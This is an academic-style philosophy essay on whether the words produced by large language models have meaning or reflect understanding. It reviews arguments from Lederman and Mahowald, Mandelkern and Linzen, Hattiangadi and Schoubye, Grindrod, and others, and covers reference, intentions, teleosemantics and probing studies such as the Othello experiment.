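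The raters are more like Turing's experimenter, who judges how well each child machine has learned. They can make some kinds of answer more likely, but the model could already write fluent sentences before they saw any. Arguably, a language model has no designer at all, if a designer has to have thought of the rules, as Schank's programmers did.

The people who built Schank's system also knew what its words meant. According to the inheritance version of the designer objection, conscious designers pass intentionality on to what they make. This version assumes that the people who make a system are also the ones who know what its words mean. For a language model, someone defending the objection has to choose between the engineers, who made the system, and the people who wrote its training text, who knew what the words were about.

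Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider whether very general intentions on the engineers' part could be enough to give a model's output meaning. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has thought about. The reading still seems to be about that temperature, because the thermometer's maker intended all its readings to indicate temperatures. Perhaps the engineers similarly intend whatever their model writes to mean what it would normally mean in English.

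Lederman and Mahowald object that engineers can build the same model for different reasons. If Team A wants to measure how probable sentences are and Team B wants a chatbot, it would be odd if only Team B's model produced meaningful text. A defender could answer that purposes do sometimes make this kind of difference, as they did for the coin machine in Panama. But the coin machine's internal state had no meaning until people gave the machine a function, while "Shakespeare was born in 1564" was already an English sentence before either team started work. A reader could learn the same thing from either model's output.

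The raters are an unlikely source of meaning for a similar reason. Lederman and Mahowald note that models also produce apparently meaningful text without any human feedback. That leaves the people who wrote the training text as the most plausible source, but it isn't obvious how a sentence that none of them wrote could get its meaning from them.

### Joining a linguistic community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Ants crawling through sand might happen to leave tracks in the shape of those words, or a logic student called Luke might send them in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved it, while the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

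Luke has never met Peano and has read only one sentence about him, which is false, so Luke's knowledge can't be what connects his use of the name to Peano. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the connection comes from a chain of earlier uses that leads back to Peano, and Luke joined that chain when he read the sentence. The text that engineers use to train a model has the same sort of history. Mandelkern and Linzen's key premise is that a word refers if its user belongs to a community whose use of the word goes back to the right thing. They don't claim to have shown that language models belong to such a community, but they find the usual reasons for excluding them unconvincing.

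Mandelkern and Linzen use an imagined case to show that isolation from the world doesn't prevent someone from referring to things in it. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text. He gradually learns to send sensible messages, including one asking people to get him out. Most people would presumably agree that he has joined our linguistic community and can refer to Peano, and that seems right. But Izzy is a human being who wants to leave the chamber. His case suggests that a mind can refer to things it has only read about, but it is weaker evidence about something that may not have a mind.

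The main objection is that speakers must intend to use a word as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make this objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, though they agree that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. They cite an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark, he is no longer referring to the emperor, even though he learned the name from people who were referring to the emperor. They reject "weak deference", their term for the view that acquiring a word from a community is enough.

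Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a speaker may need a lightweight intention to follow the community's usage, one that a young child could have without being able to describe it. They leave open whether a language model can have such an intention.

Kripke's aardvark example doesn't settle that question, because the pet's owner has decided to use the name "Napoleon" for something else, whereas a language model presumably hasn't decided anything. If a recording of a history lecture plays in an empty room, the word "Napoleon" still refers to the emperor, even though the loudspeaker has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the recording only repeats a sentence the lecturer intended, whereas a language model writes sentences nobody intended.

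### An argument that the words mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs are meaningless. They hold that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions and other attitudes, and that language models don't have them.

In support of the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita who sees something in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

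An example with an ambiguous word might show only that some of a model's sentences are ambiguous, but the argument is meant to apply to every expression. Marks on paper could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and even within English, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain. Something has to connect a particular use of a word with a particular set of conventions. According to the argument, this takes intentions and beliefs about meaning, which may be implicit.

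Automated announcements are a problem for that first premise. At three in the morning, a railway computer combines recorded phrases to announce that the train to Leeds is running late. Nobody intended that announcement, and the staff may all be asleep. Yet a passenger can learn something about the train from it, and the announcement is false if the train is on time.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye might trace the meaning of an automated railway announcement back to the people who set up the system. They would then be allowing, as the inheritance version does, that the necessary intentions can belong to a designer and not to whatever produces the sentence. This gives the inheritance version only limited support when the system is a language model. The railway's engineers recorded the word "late" and decided when the computer should play it, but no engineer decided when a language model should write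 "bat" or which kind of bat the word should mean.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support their second premise, that models lack the right attitudes, partly by saying that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the equipment. This is true at the start of the process. But Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that the model then repeatedly replaces each word's vector with one that takes account of the words around it, so "bat" needn't have the same vector in a sentence about caves as in one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could fairly answer that the new vector is still just a list of numbers, which people might interpret in many ways. The ambiguity of "bat" then adds little to their case, which rests on the general claim that a model learns only which tokens tend to go together.

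They also contrast the randomness in a model's choice of words with how Sita chooses hers. This seems minor, since engineers can turn the randomness off, and hardly anyone would say that doing so gives a model intentions.

If the outputs are meaningless, it's surprising that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by saying that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. Someone who asks which mammals can fly will take the answer "a bat" to be about the animal, because that is the useful reading. In their view, nothing about the output itself makes this reading correct.

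Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also emphasises the reader, but thinks people give a model's outputs their standing in a conversation by interpreting them, judging whether they are correct and taking responsibility for using them. On this view, no increase in the model's abilities would change that. We do hold people, not the model, responsible for relying on a false answer. But a theory that relies on readers has to explain what is wrong with the ants' sentence, which is just as easy to read as Luke's.

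### The library and the invented name

Lederman and Mahowald give a more detailed account of how authors could pass meaning on to a machine's output. They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or printing press, and call their version "bibliotechnism". On this view, a model has no beliefs or intentions, and its words have only the meaning they derive from human writing.

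A photocopy can be about something even if nobody meant to make it. If a page of a Shakespeare biography falls out of its binding and blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy is still about Shakespeare. Language models are a harder case because they write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald reply with the example of a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The name comes from one source and the rest of the sentence from another, and the program preserves the grammar that joins them.

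Their key premise is that a new sentence can inherit its meaning if the process behind it responds to the right features of the original text. A program that picks single words at random doesn't respond to those features. If it ever printed a sensible sentence, each word would have a meaning but the sentence as a whole would not, because the words would be in that order by chance. A language model does respond to such features, because it produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

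Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the model is responding to statistical patterns, not intelligibility. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English\* would end up with the same parameters and give the same outputs as one trained on English.

This objection fails because people who speak English\* can understand texts in it just as well as we can understand English texts. The example changes what the text means but not whether anyone can understand it. A photocopier would also make identical copies of an English page and an English\* page, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are typically meaningful. Their stronger point is that a photocopy keeps its meaning because the machine doesn't change the text. A language model breaks up millions of texts and writes something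 new, and it's harder to say when a process like that preserves meaning.

If the library account works, people have passed meaning on to the model's words, but mainly as authors rather than as designers. Lederman and Mahowald also say that a system can produce meaningful text without understanding it, as photocopiers do.

They then raise a problem for their own account. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But probably no author had ever called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

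In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes it using those names. No author could have referred to the parts of a picture that didn't exist yet. Lederman and Mahowald expect that models can do this, but they assume it for the sake of argument and don't test it.

The engineers had never heard of Marion Starlight either. Lederman and Mahowald argue against the idea that the user supplied the reference by asking for a new name. A random process could have generated the same request, they say, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre. They suggest that the simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for him. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, so the invented name would be evidence that the model has intentions.

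A simpler program casts doubt on this. Suppose somebody takes an encyclopedia article about Robespierre and uses find-and-replace to change his name to "Marion Starlight" throughout. The article is still about Robespierre, and nobody would say that find-and-replace intended anything. The descriptions around the name show who it refers to, and people wrote those descriptions. Lederman and Mahowald could reply that GPT-4 had no article to alter and that it could answer new questions about Starlight. This makes it more useful to talk about the model's intentions than about those of find-and-replace. But only somebody who already agrees with Dennett will think that this usefulness shows the intentions are real.

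### Whether training can direct a model at the world

Teleosemantic theories offer another way for a model to get meaning, because they count learning as a source of functions. Grindrod reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions for an internal state to be about something. The state must have a causal or informational link to that thing, and the system must have acquired a function that involves the world.

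The link is the easier condition to meet. We can think about Aristotle only because of what other people wrote, and the same texts connect a language model to him. The function is harder, because ordinary training adjusts a model to predict the next word-piece, and that task seems to concern only relations between words.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model may acquire the function of producing answers that match the world through human feedback, if raters mark down false answers and the training procedure adjusts the parameters accordingly. They suggest that a model might also acquire such functions from examples in a prompt, or by learning the rules of a game from records of play. They say that they are not addressing whether language models understand anything.

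Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model has meaningful states, since it is a comparatively marginal procedure and models such as GPT-3 were already impressive without it. This objection isn't decisive, because a function doesn't have to be impressive to count in teleosemantic theories. A short period of learning could give a rat's internal state the function of indicating food, even if most of the rat's abilities came from somewhere else.

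The raters' mistakes make it harder to say what the model's function is. Suppose most raters believe the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. They will give lower ratings to a model that denies it, and training will make the false answer more likely. The model's function could be to say what is true or to say what raters believe, and both descriptions fit equally well when the raters are right. Millikan and Neander disagreed in much the same way about whether a frog's signal represents food or small, dark, moving things.

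*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also raises the possibility that models could be just as successful without any such connection to the world. If so, their success would not be evidence that they have one.

Grindrod thinks these arguments start in the wrong place. He agrees that a model trained only to predict text probably has no internal states with mental content, but he doesn't think this makes its words meaningless. The words belong to a public language that existed before the model did. In Millikan's theory, linguistic forms have functions of their own, which help explain why people keep using them. So if a model produces the word "hamburger" in the right way, the word could be meaningful even if the model has no thought about hamburgers.

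English speakers had already given "hamburger" its function, so neither the engineers nor the raters supplied it. Grindrod also considers Gareth Evans's account of names. On that account, a model can use an existing name meaningfully, but it can't be a "producer" in the practice of using it. Evans's producers are the people who know the bearer of a name and keep others supplied with information about it.

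Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that Millikan's theory can't justify attributing mental properties to a language model, even if the theory is true and applies to such models. A model might produce words that correspond to the world without doing so intentionally. They are right, but this isn't an objection to Grindrod, who set aside intelligence and consciousness at the start and asked only about the meaning of the words. Their reply does rule out inferring that a model has a mind from the fact that its words have meaning.

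### A board that nobody put there

Whether a language model learns only which tokens go together is partly an empirical question. Researchers often investigate it by training a probe, a second and usually simpler program, to read some property off the model's vectors. Grindrod describes a study in which probes showed that the language model BERT encodes parts of speech and whether two expressions refer to the same thing, even though its training text had no labels for either.

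Freire and colleagues report that Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-like model only to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs. Li and colleagues found that the model had developed an internal representation of the state of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed.

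Altering the Othello model's representation of the board was an important part of the experiment because it gave evidence that the model was using that representation to predict moves. Freire and colleagues warn that a probe may find information in a model that the model never uses, much as a doctor can tell someone's age from an X-ray although the bones do nothing with the information.

The review also describes Gurnee and Tegmark's study of Llama 2, a family of language models Meta released in 2023. They found linear representations of space and time, roughly meaning that a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model can indicate where a place is or when something happened.

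These results count against the claim that a model trained on prediction can learn only patterns among tokens, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye use to support their second premise. They don't bear on the first premise, that meaning requires intentions, and they don't show what the model's internal structure is about. The model could develop the same representation if it were trained only on Othello games that a computer generated from the rules, even if nobody had ever made a real board. Grindrod similarly argues that a model could learn to continue text very well in an artificial language whose words refer to nothing, so success at prediction doesn't guarantee a connection to the world.

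The Othello result is awkward for the inheritance version, whatever the representation is about. The researchers knew what an Othello board was, but they didn't build one into the model. They trained it on a prediction task, and the representation developed because it helped with that task. If the representation is the beginning of a grasp of the game, the model didn't get that grasp from a designer.

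### When nobody had the answer

The credit version holds that any understanding behind the answers belongs to the designer, which is plausible only if the designer understood something relevant to them. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) similarly assumes that someone, whether "a programmer, a linguist, a culture", had to understand Chinese to write the Chinese Room's rulebook. But once the rulebook exists, it can be used to answer questions its author never considered, and Choi argues that the intelligence is then in the book.

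Choi distinguishes memorising from knowing by dividing the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of its description. A table of 100 single-digit products takes about 700 bits, so it scores log₂(100)/700, or roughly 0.01, and bigger tables score even less. A general method of multiplication stays the same length however many products it can compute, so its score keeps rising as the numbers get longer. Choi therefore counts the method, but not the table, as knowing multiplication.

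This definition gives a clear sense in which a trained model might go beyond its makers, but it requires little for knowledge. A card of instructions for long multiplication and a machine that follows them would together know how to multiply. Choi treats consciousness as a separate question and leaves understanding for another work, so the definition doesn't settle who understands the answers.

Open problems in mathematics make the test of unforeseen cases stricter. Suppose a model proves a conjecture that mathematicians have tried to prove for forty years, and a separate program checks every step. The engineers and raters didn't have the proof. If a careful search finds no earlier proof, the people who wrote the training text didn't have it either. Somebody would also need to check how much help the model received, because a mathematician who broke the problem into manageable parts may have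 supplied the main idea.

If the result survives these checks, the engineers deserve credit for building a system that could find the proof, and the authors whose definitions and methods it used deserve some too. But none of these people understood the proof before somebody read it, just as the teacher doesn't know the new story a pupil reads alone, so any understanding behind the proof wasn't theirs.

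Searle denied that an adding machine understands its totals, and he would likewise say that nobody understood the proof until a mathematician read the printout and saw why it worked. Choi claims to refute Searle's premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, at least in fields where we can specify what counts as correct. But Choi treats meaning as a selection and ordering of functions that gives correct outputs. Searle would reject that definition, since an adding machine's outputs are correct too.
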